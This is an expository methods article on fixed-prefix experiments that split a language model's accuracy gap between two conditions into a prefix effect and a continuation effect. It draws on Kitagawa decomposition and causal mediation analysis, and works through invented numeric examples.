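# Using fixed partial responses to tell whether an accuracy difference comes from which reasoning a model starts or from how it continues

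## What the method separates

A language model's accuracy on the same questions can differ between two conditions, which may be two prompts, two sampling settings, two stages of training, or two different models. The difference can arise because the model starts different lines of reasoning under the two conditions, or because it starts the same lines but continues them differently. The fixed-prefix method separates these causes. The experimenter takes the first part of a response, gives exactly that text to the model under both conditions, and compares what the model generates next.

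In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) put 64,000 tokens of unrelated text from Shakespeare's plays (a token is a word or a piece of one) before olympiad-level maths problems, and the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-27B fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. The model may have started with a poor approach more often, or it may have started just as well but continued worse, for example by stopping before it caught a mistake. The two scores are consistent with either explanation or any mixture of them.

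### How a model generates a response

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the string "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with probability 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To generate text, the software picks one token, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the probability that "the" comes next is 0.77. A different pick would lead to different probabilities, because the model conditions on the whole string, which is the prompt plus everything generated so far. Any intermediate results that the software stores to save time are also computed from that string.

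The software usually picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, which is the main reason two attempts at one problem differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a lower temperature makes the top token more likely. Jurafsky and Martin show a top token going from 0.44 at a temperature of 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1. At temperature zero the software always takes the top token, so in theory the same prompt always yields the same text. Hosted models still vary, and *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an engineering post by the AI company Thinking Machines, attributes this mainly to server load. The number of requests a server handles together affects the order in which it adds up numbers, and therefore the rounding.

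A small difference of this sort grows because every later token depends on it. This matters most for models that write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before the final answer. Traces can be very long; without the Shakespeare, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 reasoning tokens per olympiad problem. An unlucky choice of method early in such a trace remains part of the model's input as it writes the rest.

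In the experiments of *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026), changing only the first few tokens of a response could switch a model between reasoning straight through and going back to check its steps, with large differences in accuracy. On simple factual questions, opening with the word "To" produced shorter reasoning and better results than the model's default. Later sentences also affect accuracy. For *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues cut reasoning traces at successive sentences and generated new continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reached the right answer rose and fell along the trace, notably at sentences where the reasoning changed course. In *Thought Branches* (2025), Macar, Bogdan and colleagues conclude that a prompt produces a distribution over many possible chains of thought, and that a single chain is not enough to support causal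 claims.

### Supplying a partial response

A prefix is the first part of a response, given to a model as if the model had already written it. Giving a model a prefix, which practitioners call prefilling, requires an interface that accepts an unfinished response. It doesn't require changes to the model's internals, because the model works only from the text it is given. The experimenter writes, in order, the prompt, the marker that opens the model's turn, the marker that opens the reasoning (for a reasoning model), and the saved text. The experimenter adds no closing marker, so the model continues from where the saved text stops.

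Suppose a problem asks for an angle in a triangle, and the saved text reads "Place A at the origin and B at (1, 0)". The model will very probably continue with coordinates, though it may make algebra mistakes or switch to another approach. The continuation is everything the model generates after the saved text, up to and including the answer. The cut point is where the experimenter truncated the original response.

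A model can continue the same prefix in different ways, so the experimenter samples several continuations. Macar and colleagues sampled 100 at each cut. The experimenter can also get a forced answer by inserting text that makes the model stop reasoning and answer at once. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) used both methods. It divided one model's trace into ten pieces, gave a second model the first piece, then the first two, and so on, and collected five forced answers and five free continuations at every stage. It generated each trace once and reused it so that the text stayed the same across comparisons.

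### The two explanations

A model generates a response from left to right, so the probability of a complete response is the probability of its first part multiplied by the probability of the rest given that first part. Changing the condition can affect either probability.

A "changed reasoning distribution" means that different partial responses, or prefixes, become more or less likely. With Shakespeare in the prompt, the model might open with coordinates less often but continue any given opening as it did before. A "changed reasoning process" means that the model continues the same prefix differently. For example, it might open with coordinates as often as before, and in the same words, but then make more mistakes in the algebra or check less of it. Both changes can happen together, and one can raise accuracy while the other lowers it. The prefix effect is the part of the accuracy gap that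 comes from the changed distribution of prefixes, and the continuation effect is the part that comes from continuing the same prefixes under a changed condition.

These definitions depend on the cut point. A bad substitution in the sixth sentence is part of the continuation if the cut comes after the third sentence, but part of the prefix if it comes after the tenth. Nothing in the model marks a boundary between starting a line of reasoning and continuing it, so the experimenter has to choose the cut point, and any claim about the two effects is relative to that choice.

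"Process" is also a slightly misleading word. Here it means the model's behaviour after a given text, and implies nothing about the computation inside. The method tests whether the probabilities of the continuations differ between conditions. The intermediate values the model computes for the prefix tokens will differ in any case, because with Shakespeare in front, other tokens precede them. Conversely, two versions of a model might reach identical continuations through different internal computations, and a fixed-prefix experiment would find no difference between them.

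### Why final scores, trace lengths and word counts cannot decide

A drop in final accuracy can come from a change in which approach a model chooses or in how well it carries that approach out. In an invented example, a model tries to solve a geometry problem either with coordinates or by chasing angles. Without the Shakespeare, it chooses coordinates in 75% of attempts and succeeds in 80% of those, while chasing angles succeeds 40% of the time, so its overall accuracy is 70%. With the Shakespeare, accuracy falls to 60%. The model could now be choosing coordinates only half the time, with both success rates unchanged, or it could still be choosing coordinates 75% of the time, with success rates of 70% and 30%. Collecting more final answers would measure the 60% more precisely but wouldn't distinguish between these explanations.

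Fixed prefixes can show whether the accuracy difference comes from how the model continues its reasoning or from which reasoning it starts. The experimenter takes coordinate openings that the model generated without the Shakespeare and has the model continue them with the Shakespeare in the prompt. If the success rate falls from 80% to 70%, the model has become less accurate at continuing those openings, but if the rate stays at 80%, it has not.

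Comparing success rates among finished responses that use the same method does not rule out different openings as the cause of an accuracy difference. The coordinate solutions that the model writes under the Shakespeare prompt may begin with clumsier set-ups than those it writes without the prompt, and this could lower their success rate. Having the model continue the same partial response with and without the prompt removes that possibility, at least for the text before the cut.

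Trace length has the same ambiguity. Qwen3.5-27B's average fell from 28,771 tokens to 16,415 when the Shakespeare was added. The model may have started with more direct approaches, or it may have stopped sooner after the same text. Length is also a poor proxy for accuracy, because a model can keep writing long after its answer has settled. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made Qwen3 models give an answer after every sentence of reasoning. With the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, the answer changed in only 32% of queries, and in those the model wrote an average of 760 more tokens after the last change. Simple rules for stopping early saved about 500 tokens per query, with a 2% drop in accuracy. A condition that shortens traces may therefore remove text that had little effect on the answer, or text in which the model would have corrected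 an error, and the token count can't distinguish the two.

Words such as "Wait" often mark where a model turns back to check itself. When Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, "Wait" appeared 30% less often than without the hint. The hint may have made the model less likely to turn back after a given sentence. But the hinted traces also contain different sentences, and a model has fewer occasions to check itself when its reasoning runs smoothly to a plausible answer. Rodionov and colleagues raise the same doubt about the less frequent self-checks in their own traces, and test it by continuing fixed text under different prompts.

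### Where the design came from

Researchers first truncated chains of thought to study a different question, whether the written reasoning affects the model's answer at all. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) used a 175-billion-parameter assistant model on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They sampled 100 chains of thought per question, which were very short by present standards, averaging about four sentences. They truncated each chain after every sentence, and also removed it entirely, then asked the model to answer from what remained. They counted how often that answer matched the one given after the complete chain.

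The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

Lanham and colleagues' truncation design varies the amount of text under a single condition, whereas a fixed-prefix comparison gives the same text under different conditions. They also scored whether the model's answer matched its own earlier answer, right or wrong, while the aim here is to explain a gap in accuracy. Reasoning text can change many answers with little effect on accuracy. In their results, truncation affected answers on LogiQA, a set of logic questions, more strongly than on all but one of the eight tasks, yet the chain of thought raised accuracy there by only about one percentage point.

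Showing that a model's answer depends on its reasoning text does not explain why accuracy differs between two conditions. The answer may depend heavily on the reasoning while both conditions produce the same mix of reasoning, in which case the prefix effect is zero. Such a test would explain the gap only if it showed that the text before the cut had no influence on the answer under either condition. Swapping prefixes then could not change the accuracy, so the whole gap would have to be a continuation effect. Even then, the truncation test would need careful interpretation, because it forces an answer at the cut, before the model can correct a mistake it would have found later.

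Macar and colleagues collected 40 questions on which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" pulled the model towards a wrong option. For each question, they chose a chain of thought that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved increasingly long portions of that reasoning into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more they moved, the more often the model ended on the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. The text alone could therefore carry some of the hint's influence. To measure how much the hint adds once the text is fixed, one would also have to continue the same portions with the hint still in the prompt.

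*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) compares both the reasoning a model starts and how it continues at two stages of training. Each version of the model generated its own reasoning and was then given both its own and the other's. Reasoning from the later version led to better results, but the two versions responded similarly when given the same text.

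## Writing the accuracy difference as a sum of two effects

An experimenter takes prefixes from two conditions and continues each set under both, which gives four accuracy scores. Two are the ordinary accuracies whose difference needs explaining. The other two come from mixed responses, which the model starts under one condition and finishes under the other. Subtracting these scores gives the prefix effect and the continuation effect.

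### The four crossed scores

Call the baseline condition 0 and the changed condition 1. In the Shakespeare experiment, condition 0 is the problem alone and condition 1 is the problem preceded by the plays. Let x be a problem and h a prefix. V_j(x, h) is the probability that the model answers x correctly when it continues h under condition j. If 60 out of 100 sampled continuations of a prefix are correct under condition 1, V_1 for that prefix is about 0.6.

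The two conditions also differ in how often they lead to each prefix. Let p_i(h | x) be the probability that the model, working on x under condition i, writes h before the cut. The crossed score A(i, j) is the average of V_j over prefixes from condition i:

A(i, j) = average over x of Σ_h p_i(h | x) · V_j(x, h)

The first index is the source condition and the second is the continuation condition. For example, A(1, 0) is the model's accuracy when the Shakespeare is in the prompt for the start of each response but not for the rest.

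A(0, 0) and A(1, 1) are the ordinary accuracies, because cutting a response and sampling the rest again under the same condition gives another response from the same distribution. The experimenter can therefore test the set-up by measuring A(0, 0) from continued saved prefixes and comparing it with the accuracy of uninterrupted responses. If the two differ by more than sampling error, something is wrong with the set-up, perhaps a missing marker in the prompt.

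The experimenter crosses the conditions separately for each problem and then averages over problems, so that each problem has the same weight in all four scores. Otherwise, a difference in the mix of problems could be mistaken for an effect of the prefixes.

### Splitting the gap

Adding and subtracting A(1, 0) leaves the accuracy gap unchanged but splits it into two parts:

A(1, 1) − A(0, 0) = [A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)] + [A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)]

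The prefix effect is A(1, 0) − A(0, 0). The model continues under condition 0 in both scores, and only the source of the prefixes changes. The continuation effect is A(1, 1) − A(1, 0), where the prefixes come from condition 1 throughout and only the continuation condition changes. For a single problem, the definition of A gives

prefix effect = Σ_h [p_1(h | x) − p_0(h | x)] · V_0(x, h)

continuation effect = Σ_h p_1(h | x) · [V_1(x, h) − V_0(x, h)]

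The prefix effect is zero if both conditions produce every prefix equally often, and the continuation effect is zero if every prefix is equally likely to lead to a correct answer under both. Either effect can also be zero when the conditions do differ in these ways, because gains on some prefixes or problems can cancel losses on others.

The experimenter could just as well have added and subtracted A(0, 1):

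A(1, 1) − A(0, 0) = [A(1, 1) − A(0, 1)] + [A(0, 1) − A(0, 0)]

Now the prefix effect is A(1, 1) − A(0, 1), with the model continuing under condition 1, and the continuation effect is A(0, 1) − A(0, 0), on prefixes from condition 0. The two orderings usually give different numbers. They differ by the interaction:

interaction = A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) − A(0, 1) + A(0, 0)

For a single problem, this equals Σ_h [p_1(h | x) − p_0(h | x)] · [V_1(x, h) − V_0(x, h)]. It is non-zero when the success rates of the prefixes that become more common under condition 1 change by more, or less, than those of the rest. An experimenter who measures only one mixed score gets only one ordering and can't tell how much the other would differ.

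The mixed score cancels in either sum, so the two parts add up to the gap even if a bug has made A(1, 0) wrong. Their adding up is therefore no evidence that either part is right. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) estimates the direct effect of one action by an AI agent, with all later actions held fixed at what they were, and subtracts it from the total to get the indirect effect. An earlier version reported that the two parts matched the total to within 5.55 × 10⁻¹⁷. The revised version drops this number because it tested only the computer's subtraction, and relies instead on a comparison that could have failed. In a chain of steps with effects known from a hand calculation, the estimated indirect share of the first step matched the correct value of 0.5.

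### A two-strategy example

Suppose a model solves a counting problem either by deriving a formula or by listing the cases, and we cut its response just after it chooses a method. To keep the arithmetic short, we treat all formula openings as one prefix and all listing openings as another. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Opening | Share, condition 0 | Share, condition 1 | Accuracy, condition 0 | Accuracy, condition 1 |
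|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Listing | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The four scores are:

A(0, 0) = 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.71

A(1, 0) = 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.62

A(0, 1) = 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.645

A(1, 1) = 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.54

Accuracy falls by 0.17. Changing the prefixes first gives a prefix effect of 0.62 − 0.71 = −0.09 and a continuation effect of 0.54 − 0.62 = −0.08. Changing the continuation condition first gives a continuation effect of 0.645 − 0.71 = −0.065 and a prefix effect of 0.54 − 0.645 = −0.105. The interaction is 0.54 − 0.62 − 0.645 + 0.71 = −0.015.

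The interaction is negative because condition 1 lowers accuracy more for listing than for formulas (by 0.10 against 0.05) and also moves 30% of the responses from formulas to listing. Those responses lose an extra 0.05 each, which adds 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 to the drop. This loss occurs only when both changes happen, so it can't be attributed to either alone. The prefix effect accounts for 62% of the drop if the loss is included in it, or 53% if the loss is included in the continuation effect instead. The ordering determines which, so a report that gives one figure without naming the ordering is incomplete.

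The choice of ordering makes little difference here, but it can reverse the sign of the prefix effect when each condition works best with its own prefixes. Suppose condition 0 produces formula openings 90% of the time and listings otherwise, and succeeds on 80% of the formulas and 50% of the listings. Condition 1 produces listings 90% of the time, and succeeds on 80% of the listings and 50% of the formulas. Both conditions then score 0.77, and both mixed scores are 0.53. The prefix effect is −0.24 in one ordering and +0.24 in the other, and the interaction is 0.48. Averaging the orderings gives a prefix effect of zero, which is arithmetically correct but hides how much better each condition does with its own prefixes.

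### Why the split depends on the cut point

Two extreme cuts are enough to prove that the split depends on the cut point.

If the cut comes before the first token, every prefix is empty in both conditions. Swapping prefixes then changes nothing, so A(1, 0) = A(0, 0) and A(0, 1) = A(1, 1). The prefix effect is zero in both orderings, and the continuation effect is the whole accuracy difference.

Now suppose the prefix is a complete response, including its answer. Nothing remains to generate, so V_0(x, h) and V_1(x, h) are both 1 if the answer is correct and both 0 if it isn't. Then A(1, 0) = A(1, 1) and A(0, 1) = A(0, 0), so the continuation effect is zero and the prefix effect is the whole gap. If the gap is not zero, the prefix effect must change somewhere between these cuts.

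Comparing different cuts also shows where in the response the accuracy changes. For a cut after token t, A(1, 0) is the accuracy when the model generates the first t tokens under condition 1 and the rest under condition 0. If the cut moves one token later, the model generates one more token under condition 1, so the change in A(1, 0) is the effect of that token's condition alone. The prefix effect at any cut is the sum of these changes up to the cut, and the continuation effect is the sum of the changes after it. Each change can be positive or negative, so the prefix effect need not grow steadily and can exceed the whole gap before falling back.

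The sizes of the two effects depend on where the responses are cut, even when the model's behavior is the same. In the counting example, suppose every response in every condition begins by restating the problem in the same words, and only then chooses between a formula and a list. A cut after the restatement gives a prefix effect of 0 and a continuation effect of −0.17. A cut just after the choice gives −0.09 and −0.08 if the prefixes are changed first. A cut after the answer gives −0.17 and 0.

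The continuation effect therefore covers every choice the model makes after the cut, including choices of strategy. If condition 1 makes the model abandon a list halfway through and guess, and the cut comes before that point, the lost accuracy counts as a continuation effect, though most people would call it a change of approach. A continuation effect alone is therefore not evidence of weaker algebra or less checking. How much the model can still change its strategy after the cut depends on how early responses commit to a method, which has to be measured.

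Measuring at several cuts shows how the split between the two effects changes with where the response is cut. *Reasoning that Travels* uses ten successive prefixes of each trace, cut at sentence ends chosen to give the ten segments nearly equal token counts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) mixes two models far more finely. A base model writes most of the response, and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning supplies about 4.5% of the tokens, with both models reading the same prefix at each step.

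### The same arithmetic in demography and economics

This decomposition comes from demography. Two populations can have different death rates because one is older, or because people of the same age die at different rates. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting the difference in death rates into a part due to each cause. Age groups correspond to prefixes, the age distribution to p_i, and the death rate at each age to V_j.

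*Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) gives Kitagawa's two-part formula, which multiplies each difference in population shares by the average of the two groups' rates, and each difference in rates by the average of their shares. This is the same as averaging the two orderings. In the counting example, it gives a prefix effect of −0.0975 and a continuation effect of −0.0725. Kitagawa also had a three-part version that keeps the interaction separate. It gives −0.09 for the prefixes, −0.065 for the continuations and −0.015 for the interaction. The three-part version is safer to publish because a reader can calculate either ordering or the average from it.

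Economists use a related method called the Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after papers that Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder each published in 1973. It uses linear regression to split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to differences in characteristics such as schooling and a part due to differences in how wages vary with those characteristics. The researcher has to choose whose regression coefficients to use when valuing the difference in characteristics, which is equivalent to the choice of ordering described earlier. Oaxaca and Sierminska show that this method gives the same results as Kitagawa's when the outcome is yes-or-no, the explanatory variables are categories, and the regression is ordinary least squares with the matching choice of reference coefficients. Right and wrong answers sorted by strategy meet the first two conditions.

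Kitagawa's method needs only shares and rates, so one can apply it to a published table of strategy frequencies and accuracies without generating new continuations. But it provides weaker evidence than a fixed-prefix experiment would, because formula openings can still differ in quality between conditions, just as people of the same age can differ in health.

### Direct and indirect effects

Epidemiologists study a version of this problem in which an exposure affects an outcome partly through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. The effect that passes through the mediator is indirect, and the rest is direct. Here the condition is the exposure, the prefix is the mediator and correctness is the outcome, so the prefix effect is indirect and the continuation effect is direct. Nabi and Shpitser (2018), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, mention a familiar experiment in which researchers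 send employers identical résumés and change only the applicant's name, from one that sounds Caucasian to one that sounds African-American. The résumé corresponds to the prefix, and because it is the same in both cases, any difference in the employers' decisions is a direct effect of the name.

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) distinguishes controlled from natural direct effects. A controlled direct effect is the effect of changing the exposure while the mediator is set to one chosen value for everybody. For a single prefix h, this is V_1(x, h) − V_0(x, h). For a natural direct effect, the mediator keeps whatever value it would have had at baseline, so the effect is A(0, 1) − A(0, 0). Without confounding, the natural direct effect is the average of the controlled ones, weighted by how often each mediator value occurs at baseline. In the counting example,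 this is 0.7 × (−0.05) + 0.3 × (−0.10) = −0.065, as before.

Natural and controlled direct effects can differ sharply. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when given a certain drug, and for whom the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect on this patient, because without the drug the patient would not take aspirin, but it has a controlled direct effect if the patient is made to take aspirin. The same difference can arise when an experimenter writes an opening and forces the model to continue from it. The change in condition may have a large effect on responses that start this way, but if the model hardly ever starts this way, that effect explains almost none of the accuracy gap.

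Pearl's natural indirect effect is A(1, 0) − A(0, 0), or −0.09 in the example. Adding the natural direct effect of −0.065 gives −0.155, which differs from the −0.17 gap by the interaction. *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (Robins, Richardson and Shpitser, 2020) gives the two sums that equal the full gap. One adds the "pure" indirect effect, A(1, 0) − A(0, 0), to the "total" direct effect, A(1, 1) − A(1, 0). The other adds the pure direct effect, A(0, 1) − A(0, 0), to the total indirect effect, A(1, 1) − A(0, 1). In each sum, the effect labeled "total" includes the interaction.

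Nguyen, Schmid and Stuart (2020) argue in *Clarifying causal mediation analysis for the applied researcher* that which pair to report depends on the question. A researcher who assumes there is a direct effect and wants to know whether the mediator adds anything should measure the direct effect first, from the baseline, and then the indirect effect. The order is reversed for a researcher who assumes the mediator matters and wants to know whether there is also a direct effect. In a fixed-prefix study, this second case means using A(1, 1) − A(1, 0) to test whether the Shakespeare still lowers accuracy after accounting for the change in openings. When a researcher has neither question in mind, Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting both pairs. They don't consider the lack of a single answer a defect, because expecting one assumes that the two effects never interact.

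### What an experimenter who sets the prefix can estimate

In medicine the natural effects are hard to measure, because one would have to observe how much aspirin each patient takes without the drug, then give the same patient the drug along with that amount of aspirin. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that even a randomised crossover trial of the exposure cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. Also randomising an intervention that blocks the mediator is not enough when the exposure and the mediator interact.

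Patients' hidden traits are part of the difficulty. Robins and colleagues illustrate this with two invented studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. Patients in a trial can visit a clinic that treats a dangerous side effect, while people outside the trial buy the drug themselves and have no clinic. The aim is to estimate how much the clinic would help if people took the drug as they do outside the trial. Some people are more willing to accept treatment in general, so they are more likely to buy the drug and would also be more likely to use a clinic if they had one. The standard formula then gives a wrong answer, and no experiment that varies only trial membership and the drug would reveal the error.

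In suitable cases, Robins and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting the exposure into parts. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other toxins in a cigarette don't affect blood pressure. A trial of nicotine-free cigarettes would then directly measure what happens when smokers have the blood pressure of non-smokers.

In a fixed-prefix experiment, the experimenter chooses the source condition and the continuation condition separately, so A(0, 1) is one arm of an ordinary two-by-two experiment. Unlike a patient, the model carries nothing over from the source condition except the saved text. The experimenter can measure all four scores, the effects under both orderings, the interaction, and the controlled effect for any prefix.

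This depends on three assumptions. First, the prompt and prefix must contain everything from the first part of a response that can affect the rest. They don't if the interface hides part of the reasoning, or if the model has edited files that the experimenter doesn't restore. Second, the random draws for the continuation must be independent of those that produced the prefix. They usually are, but may not be if the experimenter reuses a random seed. Third, the prefixes must be a fair sample from the source condition. If the experimenter saves only prefixes of wrong answers, the scores describe only those prefixes, and the two effects no longer add up to the original accuracy difference.

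Nguyen and colleagues would describe the estimates as interventional effects, because the experimenter draws each prefix at random from those the source condition produces for the problem. Interventional and natural effects have the same averages unless the exposure affects another variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. The earlier text can't be such a variable when the mediator is the exact prefix, which includes that text, but it can be when the mediator is only a strategy label. For example, the Shakespeare might make the model set up a problem clumsily, which might both steer it towards listing and lower its chance of success. Drawing a new opening with the same label would break that link and change the score.

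All of these quantities are averages over many continuations, so they don't show whether a particular failed response would have succeeded under the other condition. That depends on how the experimenter matches the random draws in the two runs.

### Earlier uses with chains of thought

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) applied mediation analysis to chains of thought in *Making Reasoning Matter*, using twelve models and three reasoning tasks. They treated the problem as the exposure and the whole chain as the mediator. GPT-4 wrote an altered version of each problem, such as changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to a question about Neptune. They measured the indirect effect as the drop in accuracy when the original problem was paired with the altered problem's chain. To get the direct effect, they paired the altered problem with the original chain.

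On StrategyQA, a set of commonsense questions, GPT-4 had an indirect effect of 40.0 percentage points and a direct effect of 22.2, while ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 15.3 and a direct effect of 9.1. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, ChatGPT had an indirect effect of 56.3 points and a direct effect of only 1.01, but GPT-4's direct effect (30.01) was larger than its indirect effect (21.01). Paul and colleagues concluded that models do not reliably use their reasoning steps when they answer.

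These numbers do not decompose an accuracy gap in the sense used here. The intervention changes the question and often the correct answer, so a large indirect effect mostly means that the model followed a reasoning chain written for a different question. Paul and colleagues also measured both effects from the same starting point, so the two need not add up to the total effect. For models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, they supplied chains written by GPT-4 and called the result a "controlled indirect effect", although only direct effects have a controlled version in Pearl's scheme.

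*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) is closer to the fixed-prefix design because it keeps the question the same and adds a hint to the prompt. The direct effect is the hint's effect with the chain of thought held fixed, and the indirect effect is its effect through a chain that never mentions the hint. The paper measures both as changes in the model's prediction. To explain an accuracy gap, one would measure correctness instead and cut the chain before the answer is settled.

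### Reading the four scores

The table gives invented scores for the main patterns. Scores that differ by less than their sampling error count as equal, and each interpretation applies only to the chosen cut point. Averages can hide opposite patterns on different problems, so it helps to compute scores separately for each problem that has enough continuations.

| Pattern | A(0, 0) | A(1, 0) | A(0, 1) | A(1, 1) | Reading |
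|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores depend only on the source of the prefix | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.54 | The gap is all prefix effect. |
| Scores depend only on the continuation condition | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.54 | The gap is all continuation effect, which may include later strategy choices. |
| Mixed scores lie in between, interaction near zero | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.54 | Both effects contribute (−0.08 and −0.09), and the ordering doesn't matter. |
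| Mixed scores lie in between, some interaction | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.645 | 0.54 | Both effects contribute. Report both orderings. |
| Mixed scores lie outside the range of the ordinary ones, on opposite sides | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.54 | Condition 1 gives better prefixes (+0.09) but worse continuations (−0.26). The gap understates both changes. |
| Both mixed scores match A(0, 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.54 | Neither change does harm alone. The whole loss is interaction. |
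| Both mixed scores match A(1, 1) | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | Either change alone causes the whole loss, so the orderings give opposite explanations. |
| Both mixed scores fall below both ordinary ones | 0.77 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.77 | Each condition does best with its own prefixes. No single split is meaningful, and unfamiliar text may be the cause. |
| Both mixed scores exceed both ordinary ones | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 | Each condition does better with the other's prefixes. No single split is meaningful. |
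| All four scores are equal | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | There is no average effect of either kind, though effects on individual problems may cancel. |

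## Choosing which responses to reuse and where to cut them

The crossed scores are averages over saved partial responses, so they depend on which responses the experimenter saves and where each one is cut.

### Building the prefix set

For every problem, the experimenter samples the same number of complete responses under each condition, say ten, using the sampling settings that produced the original accuracy difference, and keeps all of them. If six of the ten open in nearly the same way, all six stay, because p_i measures how often each opening occurs. Picking one typical response per problem or removing near-duplicates would mean the set was no longer a sample from the model's own distribution.

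Wrong responses stay too, and so do unfinished ones, which hit the token limit before reaching an answer. Longer traces tend to be less accurate (Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues, 2026, *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*), probably because models write more when they are struggling. Discarding unfinished responses would therefore remove failures, and more of them from whichever condition produces longer traces. There is also no practical reason to discard them, because the first 1,000 tokens make a usable prefix whether or not the model finished the response.

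### Keeping only correct responses

It is tempting to save only responses that reached the right answer, on the grounds that they contain good reasoning. An invented example shows what goes wrong. Suppose that by the cut, a response has either a sound set-up or a flawed one. The model produces sound set-ups 90% of the time under condition 0 and 60% of the time under condition 1. Under both conditions, it goes on to answer correctly from 90% of the sound set-ups and 10% of the flawed ones. The two accuracies are

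0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The gap is −0.24, and all of it is prefix effect.

Suppose the experimenter keeps only the responses that ended correctly. Among these, the share with a sound set-up is 0.81 / 0.82, or 99%, for condition 0, and 0.54 / 0.58, or 93%, for condition 1. New continuations of these prefixes succeed at rates of 0.890 and 0.845, so the estimated prefix effect is only −0.045. The filter hides four-fifths of the effect because it removes the flawed set-ups that caused it. Keeping only wrong responses exaggerates the effect, to −0.29. Comparing A(0, 0) with the accuracy of uninterrupted responses would reveal the error, since the filtered prefixes give 0.89 and uninterrupted responses give 0.82.

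Real traces show the same pattern. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) truncated traces from five models on four maths and science benchmarks and generated a new ending for each. They cut GPT-OSS-20B's traces on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems, three-quarters of the way through. Prefixes from correct traces led to the correct answer again 87.8% of the time. Prefixes from wrong traces led to the same wrong answer 42.6% of the time, so they reached the correct answer at most 57.4% of the time. Both figures are averages over the same problems, so problem difficulty doesn't explain the difference.

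Less obvious filters can cause similar problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) looked for the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. They dropped traces where the model could already answer correctly without reasoning, and traces where reasoning raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. They acknowledge that this favours problems on which reasoning helps. That suits their question, but in a comparison of two conditions the same filter could remove, for example, 10% of the traces from one condition and 40% from the other.

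### Ways of choosing the cut point

The simplest rule is to cut every response after a fixed number of tokens, such as 500. Both conditions then supply the same amount of text. But 500 tokens may contain a whole plan in a terse trace and only a restatement of the problem in a wordy one, and the cut may fall in the middle of an equation. Responses shorter than the cutoff stay in the set as complete prefixes, and each keeps its original score under both continuation conditions.

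Moving the cut to the end of the current sentence avoids half-written equations. However, Scalena and colleagues, who split traces at closing punctuation, note that a model may settle on an answer partway through a sentence. Cutting after a fixed number of sentences also keeps more text from a condition that makes the model write longer sentences.

An event rule cuts each response where something recognisable first happens, such as the model stating a strategy or giving a candidate answer. This makes the two effects easier to interpret. If the cut comes just after the first stated strategy, the prefix effect covers the initial choice of method and the continuation effect covers the rest. The experimenter needs a text rule or another model to find the event, and should check by hand that it finds the event equally well in both conditions. Responses that never contain the event need a fallback,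 such as cutting at a maximum token count, because dropping them would add another filter.

*VERS* (2026), which tests a way of steering reasoning models, uses an event cut. The model must give its current answer at every paragraph break, and the cut comes once four answers in a row agree, after a median of about 540 reasoning tokens. Every arm then continues from identical text.

### Why equal percentages are not equal progress

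Many studies cut each trace at a percentage of its length, which puts short and long traces on one scale. But when the conditions produce traces of different lengths, the same percentage can fall at different stages of the reasoning.

The irrelevant Shakespeare text shortens some parts of a trace much more than others. In Qwen3-32B's traces on a set of competition maths problems, Rodionov and colleagues found that adding the text made the first candidate answer come 12.4% earlier and shortened the part after it by 36.1%. If a baseline trace had 10,000 tokens and its first candidate answer at token 5,000, the same changes would put the candidate at token 4,380 and leave 3,195 tokens after it. The candidate would then come 58% of the way through the trace instead of 50%. A cut at 55% would fall after the candidate in the baseline trace but before it in the shortened one. Swapping these prefixes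 would compare text that contains an answer with text that doesn't, so part of the resulting prefix effect would come from the cutting rule.

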